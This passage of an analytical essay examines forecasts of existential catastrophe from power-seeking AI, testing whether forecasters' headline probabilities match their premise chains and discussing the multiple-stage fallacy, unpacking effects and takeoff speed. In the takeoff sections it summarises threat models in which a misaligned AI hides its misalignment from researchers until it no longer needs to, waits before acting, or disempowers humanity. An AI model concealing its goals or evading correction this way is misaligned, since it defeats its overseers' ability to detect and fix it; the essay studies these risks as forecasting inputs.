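0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 43.5%

against a stated 65%, so his residual is logit(0.65) − logit(0.435) = 0.62 − (−0.26), or 0.88. The odds he states are about 2.4 times the odds his premises imply.

Could the missing 21.5 percentage points be catastrophes that bypass a premise? That would make up a third of his total risk, which is within the half that Carlsmith was prepared to consider. But Kokotajlo's other numbers make it hard to believe. Suppose, following Carlsmith's reply, that these catastrophes need APS systems to be feasible, and can only bypass incentives or alignment difficulty. Kokotajlo's chance that APS systems are feasible but at least one of those two premises is false is

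0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.75) = 25%

About 86% of those worlds would have to end in catastrophe to supply 21.5 points. If both premises are true, the rest of his chain gives catastrophe a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 84%. So catastrophe would be about as likely when alignment is manageable or the incentives to build APS systems are weak as when alignment is hard and the incentives are strong. Catastrophes caused by systems that fall just short of the APS definition could supply some of the difference, but they would have to be common.

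Kokotajlo gives a different explanation in a comment on the *Reviews* post. He says his real view is somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six numbers, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the alleged error of getting too low a probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps without properly conditioning each on the earlier ones. On that account, he trusts the 65% and thinks some of his premise values are too low.

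He would have to change more than one estimate. Raising alignment difficulty, his lowest value, to 100% would bring the product only to 58%. If he kept timelines at 77%, the other five would need to multiply to 84%, averaging about 97% each instead of 89%. That is very high confidence, but he may well be willing to defend it.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Lifland, 2022) reproduces the question, which asks for the probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises hold. Read literally, this excludes catastrophes that bypass a premise, and Kokotajlo's 65% can't be reconciled with his probabilities for the premises without changing some of the numbers. The table labels the same column more loosely, as an overall P(doom) by 2070.

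Eli Lifland, another forecaster, avoids the ambiguity by giving two headline numbers. He estimates a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which all six premises hold, and about a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI. The extra 5 to 10 percentage points cover catastrophes in which at least one premise fails, including cases where someone deploys a dangerous system that doesn't even look attractive to deploy. His wider estimate would be consistent with the narrower one at any value of 30% or more.

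### Why a match is weak evidence

The question asks for the chance that all six premises are true, which is the product of the six probabilities. If a reviewer multiplies them and reports the result, the headline will match the product almost exactly, whatever the probabilities are. Lifland wrote out the multiplication in his answer. Thorstad's headline is one in five million, a number that anyone is unlikely to reach by intuition. For headlines like these, the check only tests the reviewer's multiplication and rounding.

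Ben Garfinkel's residual is −0.01, one of the smallest in the table, but he calculated his 0.4% from the premises, so the match doesn't show that they agree with his intuition. In the discussion of the reviews, he says he was surprised by how small the figure was and would have guessed "closer to a couple percent". If he had put down 2%, his residual would have been 1.6, nearly twice Kokotajlo's, with stated odds about five times the implied odds. The gap would have been only 1.6 percentage points, against 21.5 for Kokotajlo.

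Garfinkel and Kokotajlo both had a direct impression of the risk that was higher than their premises implied. Garfinkel reported the product of his premises while Kokotajlo reported his impression, so the table doesn't show that Garfinkel is more consistent. Garfinkel accepts that having so many steps may have lowered his number somewhat, but he leaves open the possibility that the argument needs all of them.

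In a better test, reviewers would give their headline estimate before seeing the premises. Open Philanthropy and the forecasting company Good Judgment came close to this in their 2023 survey of superforecasters. They added a question on whether the product of each person's step-by-step estimates differed from the probability that person would have given directly, and in which direction.

### Different chains with the same total

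We can infer little about the steps behind a headline estimate, even when someone estimates the headline independently. Wallace and Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, both gave a headline of 2%. Wallace sees only a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but thinks misaligned ones will very probably do great damage if they are built and deployed. Anonymous 1 puts feasibility by 2070 at 90%, but high-impact failures at only 10% because they expect people to learn from early warnings.

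Wallace's and Anonymous 1's step-by-step estimates multiply out to similar totals, 1.7% and 2.3%, but their estimates would differ widely if somebody built an APS system. If we set the timelines probability to 100% and leave the other steps unchanged, Wallace's product rises to 17% and Anonymous 1's to 2.5%, a difference of nearly a factor of seven.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show the same thing with a shorter chain. It begins with transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Let

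- *p*₁ be the chance that it arrives within some period;
- *p*₂ the chance that it takes over decision-making if it arrives;
- *p*₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start if it takes over;
- *p*₄ the chance that, if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and it resists correction.

The last two give separate routes to doom, which the paper defines as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They can't both happen, so their probabilities add:

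P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The two economists know of no expert who has given these four probabilities. They chose the values themselves to produce totals close to well-known headline estimates, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to the people who gave those estimates. Multiplying the values therefore can't test whether those people's estimates are consistent, because many combinations of four probabilities would give the same total.

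Three of their examples give totals between 15% and 20%. The last two columns below follow from their values.

| Chain | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | P(doom) | Doom if AI takes over | AI takes over and all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18.8% | 75% | 6.3% |
| AI certain, takeover unlikely | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 19.5% | 65% | 10.5% |
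| AI certain, takeover likely, goals probably good | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15.2% | 19% | 64.8% |

In Growiec and Prettner's model, economic growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. Someone who accepts the last chain of estimates therefore expects an AI takeover to bring enormous wealth, most likely with good results. Someone who gives even odds at every step reaches a headline number less than four percentage points away, but thinks a takeover would probably be a disaster and gives a 50% chance that transformative AI won't arrive at all.

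A speaker's probability of an AI takeover limits the probability of doom they can consistently assign given a takeover. If their headline probability of doom is 19% and they think a takeover is 80% likely, the chance of doom given a takeover can be at most 19/80, or about 24%. If they think a takeover is 25% likely, it can be as high as 76%.

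## Does splitting a catastrophe into parts push the total down or up?

Kokotajlo blamed the gap between his premises and his headline estimate on the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky named the fallacy in 2016, arguing that people can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability.

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver thought Trump had to pass six stages of the contest and had at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six such chances gives 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%, according to the online reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*.

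Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things happen, but the 25% is harder to defend. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* reports an analysis by Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam, who concluded that Silver had ignored the dependence between stages. Success at one stage can change the odds at the next. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's reasoning that, in the endgame, Republicans would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating a man whom independent voters disliked and who had once supported abortion rights. That described Trump in August 2015. If he reached the endgame, he would have won a long series of primaries and would be much harder to stop.

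Yudkowsky's complaint is that people make three mistakes when they estimate: they don't condition properly on earlier steps, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, and they leave out routes that skip a step. An estimate can contain any one of these mistakes without the others.

### Why a chain can come out too low

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Averaged over the two cases, each has a 50% chance of failing, but it would be careless to multiply these 50% figures together to estimate the chance that all the safeguards fail.

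| Safeguards that must fail | Product of the 50%s | Correct probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% |

The correct figure for three safeguards is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Written as a chain of conditional probabilities, it is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89. The second and third probabilities are much higher than 50% because one safeguard's failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the others likely to fail too. With six safeguards, treating the failures as independent gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 17.

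Dependence can also make the product of the unconditional probabilities too high. If the failure of one safeguard frightened people into strengthening the rest, later failures would be less likely than their unconditional probabilities suggest.

Knowing the rule isn't always enough, because it is hard to change your mind as much over an imagined surprise as over a real one. Yudkowsky accused the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the fallacy over an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps going well. A commenter objected that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would succeed, so a world where they did would be a surprising one. Perhaps cryonics had become big and successful in that world, which would make revival technology more likely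 too. Kaufman would have had to think through explanations like this for each of about 30 probabilities.

Reluctance to use extreme probabilities distorts the total even when the steps are independent. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares noted that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. The effect is larger with longer chains. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist splits a claim whose correct probability is 90% into two dozen parts. Giving each part 95% produces a total of only 29%. To get back to 90%, each part would need about 99.6%, a figure few people would be willing to write down.

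Soares suspected that this pull towards the middle had produced much of Carlsmith's 5%. Answering 50% to every premise would give 1.6% for his six-premise version and 12.5% for his three-premise version, and 5% lies between the two. But if the pull explained everything, the shorter version should have come out about eight times as high as the longer one, and it came out slightly lower. This is weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he wrote the shorter version after he had got used to thinking in six premises, and he doubts that it does much to remove the bias.

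Omitted routes don't make the multiplication itself wrong, and Carlsmith allowed for them separately. Yudkowsky doesn't think they mattered much in Silver's forecast.

### Does survival need more things to go right?

Soares's more basic objection was that Carlsmith broke down catastrophe instead of survival. In Soares's view, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Researchers have to solve alignment in time, at least one leading company has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, and the wider world has to leave that company room to act. He illustrated this with three invented requirements for survival, to which a cautious person might give 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

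Carlsmith's report does include versions of his argument framed in terms of survival, and they give about a 95% chance of it. Soares didn't think these helped. They count humanity as safe if any one of several things goes well, so treating six questions as coin flips would give a 63 in 64 chance of survival. These versions have the same bias as the original argument because they restate the same chain of conditions in terms of survival.

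The two chains can both be right because they give different kinds of limit. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe, since it leaves out catastrophes that bypass a premise. When an outcome needs every step but the steps might not be enough, the product of their probabilities is an upper bound on the outcome's probability. Soares's invented numbers therefore cap survival at 22.5%, provided survival needs all three steps. An 80% estimate of catastrophe satisfies both limits, since it leaves a 20% chance of survival.

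So the argument depends on whether survival really requires all three of Soares's conditions. Carlsmith replied that it doesn't. Humanity might survive with very little time to prepare, for example, or a mediocre group of researchers might solve an alignment problem that turned out to be easy. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and people still have a 50% chance if any is unmet, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 39%.

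Soares partly accepts this. He agrees that the things he thinks must go right are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to manage one would probably manage others, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product. Adding items to his list can't push that chance below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence, but he thinks the chance of such a misjudgement is small, and cites the response to Covid-19. The optimist in the dialogue makes the same point against the claim that two dozen things will change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers can't get them all right on the first try. Anyone who calls it a trick to split a catastrophe into two dozen parts therefore also needs to defend splitting success that way.

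Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine a particular AI system or group of systems taking over, whereas safety requires reaching a state in which no developer anywhere deploys such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 46%. If they all used the same methods and succeeded or failed together, it would be 3%. A forecaster can easily estimate too low by picturing only one developer, or too high by picturing many and forgetting that they copy one another.

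Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought the probability of a good future was too broad a question for his report, because it would bring in people's misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI.

### The case for multiplying anyway

The chain rule is true, and one reply to the dialogue calls the belief that it isn't the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Critics of Yudkowsky's post worried that naming the error would let people dismiss any argument with several stages without finding a mistake in it. Kaufman asked for more examples of how such estimates had turned out before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used chains all the time. This is one person's memory of short-range questions, but it conflicts with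 Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

Carlsmith replies that forecasting the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too". By conjunctiveness he means the number of separate things that have to be true. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. A forecaster who didn't break this into parts would lose sight of why it is so unlikely. Even if splitting a catastrophe into parts biases the estimate, that doesn't show that forecasting it directly is better.

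He also suggested fixing poor conditioning by finding whatever makes the probabilities of the steps rise and fall together and making it a premise. In Silver's case, that might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and in the safeguards example it is whether alignment is hard. A forecaster who asks that question first, estimates each safeguard separately for the hard and easy cases, and then combines the results will get 26.6% without having to guess how much to update after five failures.

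### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of conditional probabilities in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five ways humanity might escape extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI, and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Catastrophe still possible |
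|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods fix the problem | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The book's title is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so the comparable figure is 2.6/90, or 2.9%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a rebuttal arguing that the review makes all three errors.

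Bulldog knew about the conditioning fallacy and said explicitly that he was assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms replied that stating this assumption doesn't mean the estimates reflect it. He objected especially to Bulldog's remark about taking "the outside view on each step", which suggests falling back on general uncertainty when the question is about a specific and surprising world. As an example, Harms described someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year they know nothing about. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of doom.

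If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so better methods may be more likely to fail too. In the table, raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%, and also raising the chance that people don't shut AI down from 40% to 60% brings it to 7.8%. But no correction to the last three stages can raise the total above 27%, because Bulldog thinks there is a 73% chance that humanity never reaches them. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who puts the risk above 95%, must therefore be about whether ordinary training will make AI safe.

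The charge of avoiding extreme probabilities is harder to judge. A 50% chance of failure at each of the five stages would give 3.1% overall, close to Bulldog's 2.6%, and the geometric mean of his five failure probabilities is 48%. We would expect numbers like these if Soares's complaint were right, but a person who sincerely held these views would write the same numbers. Bulldog also observed that even a 90% chance of failure at every stage gives only 59% overall, and took this as a reason to doubt doom. The same argument could be made against any claim that someone has divided into five, so it can't count against this one until we know that the five stages are separate.

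One way to test whether splitting lowers or raises the total would be to merge some of the parts. Bulldog's numbers imply that if people build superintelligence, there is a 9% chance that both ordinary training and better methods fail to align it. If he had answered that as a single question and said 20%, his total would have been 5.8%.

Harms's strongest objection is that the estimate omits some routes to catastrophe. Bulldog himself gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or disempowerment in other ways, such as through misuse, so his total for AI catastrophe is between 8% and 10.6%, and the 2.6% would be badly misleading as a headline figure. Harms also mentions gradual disempowerment, and the possibility that most powerful AI systems are aligned but a single rogue one isn't. Bulldog's chain assigns no risk to the 63% of worlds where ordinary training works. If a rogue system caused a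 catastrophe in only 5% of those worlds, that would add 3.2 percentage points and more than double his 2.6% estimate.

The arithmetic shows that the 2.6% estimate is sensitive to small risks in places where the chain includes none. Harms hasn't shown that the right number is high, though, and he doesn't offer a corrected product. He also accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

### Why a list can come out too high

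Someone who lists many separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will get a total that is much too high. The pseudonymous writer TFD calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. For example, ten mutually exclusive routes with a true probability of 1% each add up to 10%. A forecaster who gives each one 3%, because 3% already feels tiny, gets 30%. TFD notes that people seldom do this addition openly and are more likely to say that the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning there are many routes to it, which leaves the listener with an impression of high risk.

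In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested how a list of possible causes affects people's estimates of why a car fails to start. One group of students saw a diagram with seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. They put about 8 under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without the battery, fuel and engine branches, to which the first group had assigned 53 failures. Those 53 should have moved into "all other problems", raising it to about 61, but the second group put only 23 there. Experienced mechanics did little better, with a figure about half what it should have been. Splitting one branch into two also made people assign more failures to it in total.

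Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the missing probability. People may not think of causes missing from the diagram, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. All three could affect someone reading a list of AI dangers or a chain that omits other routes. But every answer in the car study had to add up to 100 failures, so the study can show how people divide a fixed total but not whether a longer list raises it.

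Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reported that splitting an event into named parts pushed the total up. One group of people put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other people gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%, 15 percentage points more for the same event. This is called the unpacking effect. Similarly, listing the alternatives to an event lowers the probability that people give to the event itself. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies, such as how many deaths in a hundred, than when they estimate probabilities.

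Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, then estimates four mutually exclusive routes to it separately and gives them 6%, 4%, 4% and 3%, which add up to 17%. Before adopting the 17%, the forecaster should estimate the good outcomes the same way. If four mutually exclusive good outcomes get 45%, 25%, 20% and 20%, the whole list adds up to 127%, which is impossible. Scaling everything down in proportion so that the total is 100% leaves catastrophe at 13.4%. Just over half of the increase from 10% to 17% therefore came from listing only the bad outcomes.

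Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' forecasts for two decades, found this problem among professionals. When he had experts work through detailed scenarios for a country's future, they raised their probabilities for so many of the possible outcomes that the total exceeded 1, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The effect was strongest among the experts most open to different points of view, who were generally the better forecasters, because they could imagine how almost any outcome could happen.

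Adding detail to a single story can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version, about 85% of the students chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, though its event was narrower.

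The conjunction fallacy, named by Tversky and Kahneman, supports Carlsmith's reply to his critics. People who judge the story of an AI takeover as a whole may find it more believable with each added detail. Estimating the steps one by one can make them notice that each detail could be false.

### The direction depends on what is split

Splitting an outcome into a chain of steps that must all happen tends to lower its estimated probability, while splitting it into a list of ways it could happen tends to raise it. The effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe therefore depends on whether the forecaster breaks down catastrophe or its avoidance.

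| | Chain of necessary steps | List of possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down catastrophe | Risk tends to come out too low | Risk tends to come out too high |
| Breaking down survival | Risk tends to come out too high | Risk tends to come out too low |

Carlsmith's and Bulldog's estimates belong in the top left, Soares's requirements for survival in the bottom left, and arguments that doom is disjunctive in the top right. A chain is most vulnerable to poor conditioning, middling probabilities and missing routes, while a list is vulnerable to overestimated small probabilities and overlapping routes. A list's total can still be too low if the list has no entry for other causes or if that entry got too little attention.

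Answers in the experiments could be checked against right answers, or at least against one another. We have no record of AI catastrophes with which to measure how large these errors are when people think about AI, or whether the ones that lower an estimate outweigh the ones that raise it. Garfinkel's premises multiplied to 0.4%, while his intuition was closer to 2%. The gap could be because multiplying the premises gave too low a number, as Yudkowsky's account suggests, or because a good story pushed his intuition too high, as Tversky and Kahneman's suggests.

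## Do headline estimates fit what the same people say about takeoff?

When Carlsmith posted a draft of his report online in 2021, Kokotajlo replied that a total of 5% failed a sanity check. His reasoning, in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, went like this:

1. There is at least an X% chance that people make APS systems by 2035. Kokotajlo put X at 60, thought anything under 30 was unreasonable, and expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10.
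2. If they do, an existential catastrophe is about 50% likely.
3. So the chance of a catastrophe from APS systems that arrive by 2035 is at least half of X. Even with X at 10, that is 5%.
4. Carlsmith's estimate covers the years to 2070, so it should be well above 5%.

The bound on a single scenario also applies to early arrival. With a headline estimate of 5%, the chance of catastrophe given early arrival can be at most 50% if early arrival has a 10% chance, 17% if it has a 30% chance and 8% if it has a 60% chance.

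If X is 10, Carlsmith could have accepted all of this and kept his 5.1% without contradiction, but the implied risks are hard to believe. He gave APS systems a 65% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, which leaves 55% for the years after 2035. Early arrivals would account for 5 percentage points of risk, and later ones for only the remaining 0.14. The chance of catastrophe would then be 50% if the systems arrive by 2035 and about 0.25% if they arrive later.

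Carlsmith replied that estimating the risk by different dates, and in different takeoff scenarios, can be a helpful consistency check. He rejected step 2 because he didn't think catastrophe would be at least 50% likely if APS systems became feasible by 2035. A lower probability can be consistent with his 5.1% total. If X is 10 and early arrivals are three times as dangerous as late ones, that total implies a risk of about 18% for early arrivals and 6% for late ones. If X is 30, the risks are about 12% and 4%.

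### Where the 50% came from

Carlsmith's premises give a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible at any time before 2070. Kokotajlo went through Carlsmith's reasons for optimism and explained which he thought would fail if it all happened by 2035.

| Premise | Carlsmith's value | What Kokotajlo expected early arrival to change |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | True by assumption |
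| Incentives | 80% | Not discussed |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | Less time for alignment research and for studying the systems |
| High-impact failures | 65% | Few or no warnings, and institutions no more competent than today's |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Developers can quickly scale the systems up until they are able to overpower people |
| Catastrophe | 95% | Not discussed |

To get from 7.9% to 50% with the incentives and catastrophe premises unchanged, the three middle premises would have to average about 87%. Raising high-impact failures and disempowerment to 100% isn't enough, because with alignment difficulty still at 40%, the result is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 30%. It is 38% if we assume that people have already built the systems, which removes the incentives premise. Kokotajlo therefore also needed early arrival to make alignment much harder, or he needed to disagree with Carlsmith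 about alignment whatever the date. He conceded that the date doesn't affect whether AI systems try to deceive people or whether they are willing to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith replied that he was more optimistic than Kokotajlo about alignment regardless of the date. He also doubted the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, because scaling up might be enough to produce an APS system by 2035 but not, soon afterwards, a system far better than humans at almost any task. He expected warnings both before and after 2035.

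Kokotajlo also complained that Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to about 10%, sounded like 90% confidence that people would solve alignment in time. But that 90% includes three kinds of success. In 60 percentage points, alignment turns out to be manageable or dangerous systems don't look worth deploying. In 14 points, some of the conditions for disaster are present but no trillion-dollar failure happens. In the last 16 points, such a failure does happen but people contain it, so they survive without having solved alignment in time.

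Kokotajlo thought that the same style of argument, in which people see warnings and pull back, would have implied a chance of nuclear winter in the twentieth century below 10%, and he thought the real chance was higher. Carlsmith answered that a nuclear war might not put enough smoke into the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter, which in any case might not permanently disempower humanity. He was sympathetic to the broader point that people sometimes keep deploying a technology after learning it could cause a global catastrophe.

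### How a fast takeoff could raise the risk

The exchange was mostly about warning shots, meaning AI disasters or near-disasters that scare people into taking the danger seriously. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives a 50% chance of one before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander is a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In most of his scenarios for a warning shot, people put AI in charge of something dangerous while it is still erratic or impatient. If AI becomes superintelligent inside a laboratory before people give it that kind of control, it will probably be clever enough to wait.

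A fast takeoff also leaves less time to fix problems. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that alignment will take much longer than three months because some failures stay hidden. An AI system that knows it is misaligned can conceal this until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test for the problem and patch it. He expects that developers will have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, with each restart adding to the delay.

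The opposing argument is that AI will do most of the alignment research. Alexander imagines millions of copies of an AI as good as the best human researchers, working for the equivalent of centuries of human time. On this view, the order of events matters more than how many months takeoff lasts. A short takeoff might be survivable if an AI that can solve alignment arrives before one that can overpower humanity. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, provided they are aligned and honest themselves.

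Takeoff speed also affects how much a lead is worth. A six-month lead is a small advantage if takeoff lasts ten years, but if takeoff lasts six months, the leading company could reach superintelligence before its rivals begin takeoff. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a fast takeoff may include a moment when one actor, or a small group, could take over the world, and everything afterwards would depend on what they chose. A lead can also reduce risk if the leader uses it to work on safety. In the better of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the leading company uses its lead of a few months to slow down and switch to a safer kind of AI. Lifland's team tried to write a version in which the company needed much longer, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

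### The dangers of a slow takeoff

A longer takeoff gives more companies and governments time to build dangerous systems, and more people time to misuse them. Lifland thinks advanced technology may favour attackers, in which case a world with many powerful AI systems would need much stronger global governance than today's. Alexander mentions that a country losing the race might be tempted to attack the winner's data centres or start a nuclear war. A slow takeoff would give that country longer to see defeat coming.

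Waiting has risks unrelated to AI. Alexander gives what he calls "fake numbers" for a 30-year international pause: a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Together they come to about 14% if the risks are independent, or 15% if they are mutually exclusive. He still thinks a pause would probably be worthwhile, and considers a five-year one an easy choice.

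A slowdown can also make a later takeoff faster. Kokotajlo warned Rodriguez and Cox that computing power would keep accumulating while countries kept to an agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. He therefore proposed that countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it broke down.

A slow takeoff also leaves room for gradual disempowerment, in which AI comes to control so much of the economy and government that people can no longer coordinate to change course. Alexander's point of no return can arrive this way. For all these reasons, a forecaster can consistently think slow takeoffs are as dangerous as fast ones. Lifland's remark that slower takeoffs are "less pressing" doesn't settle whether they are less dangerous, because his reason was that people can deal with them later,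 and he attached no probability of catastrophe to it.

### Counting the same danger twice

If a fast takeoff is more likely when AI arrives early, then some of the risk from early AI comes from fast takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that a fast takeoff is 60% likely if it arrives early and 20% likely if it arrives late. The forecaster also thinks catastrophe is 30% likely in a fast takeoff and 5% likely in a slow one, regardless of when AI arrives.

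| Scenario | Chance | Catastrophe if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Early and slow | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Late and fast | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Late and slow | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| All | 100% | | 15% |

Early arrivals contribute 10 percentage points of risk and fast takeoffs contribute 12. Adding them gives 22% instead of the correct 15%, because the 9 points from worlds with both are counted twice.

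The same mistake is harder to spot when someone adjusts a headline estimate. Learning that AI will arrive early raises this forecaster's risk estimate from 15% to 20%, an increase of a third, and learning that takeoff will be fast doubles it from 15% to 30%. Someone who applied both adjustments would get 40% for an early, fast takeoff, but the figure in the table is 30%. In this example, the date matters only as evidence about speed, so it adds nothing once the forecaster knows the speed. In reality, early arrival may add risk of its own because it leaves less time to prepare before takeoff begins.

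Kokotajlo's check avoids double-counting because his 50% estimate already includes the fast takeoff he expected. Raising the estimate again for fast takeoff would count the same risk twice.

People still disagree about how strongly early arrival and fast takeoff go together. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates AI progress thousands of times with different settings. With Lifland's settings, AI improved itself at least as explosively as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027. But Kokotajlo, who relied on this link in 2021, has since written that he isn't sure of it. If AI takes longer to arrive, more computing power will be available by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

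### What takeoff forecasts look like

Forecasters usually describe takeoff as the time between two milestones, but they choose different milestones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, measured it in his influential 2023 estimates as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

The AI Futures Project starts takeoff later, with the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding, and ends it at superintelligence. Alexander starts takeoff with AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which he calls AGI, and gives separate estimates for two endpoints.

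| Forecaster | Start | Finish | Fast end | Median | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Could do 20% of cognitive tasks | Could do all of them | 25% under 1 year | 3 years | 80% under 10 years |
| Lifland, 2025–26 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year | 2 years | 80% under about 10 years |
| Alexander, June 2026 | Could do 90% of knowledge jobs | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year | 4 years | 75% under 10 years |
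| Alexander, June 2026 | Could do 90% of knowledge jobs | Could advance technology by a century in one year | 25% under 2 years | 10 years | 75% under 50 years |

Even one person's estimate of takeoff speed can change a lot with the choice of milestones. When Davidson measured from the automation of 20% of AI research instead of 20% of all cognitive work, his probability of a takeoff in under a year fell from 25% to 10%. He expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts earlier. He also thought that going from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

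In December 2025, the model gave Lifland a 26% chance of a takeoff in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. His median and ten-year figure come from an AXRP episode released in August 2026. The interview probably dates from early that year, because in it he still puts his median for the automated coder at 2032, as he had in December.

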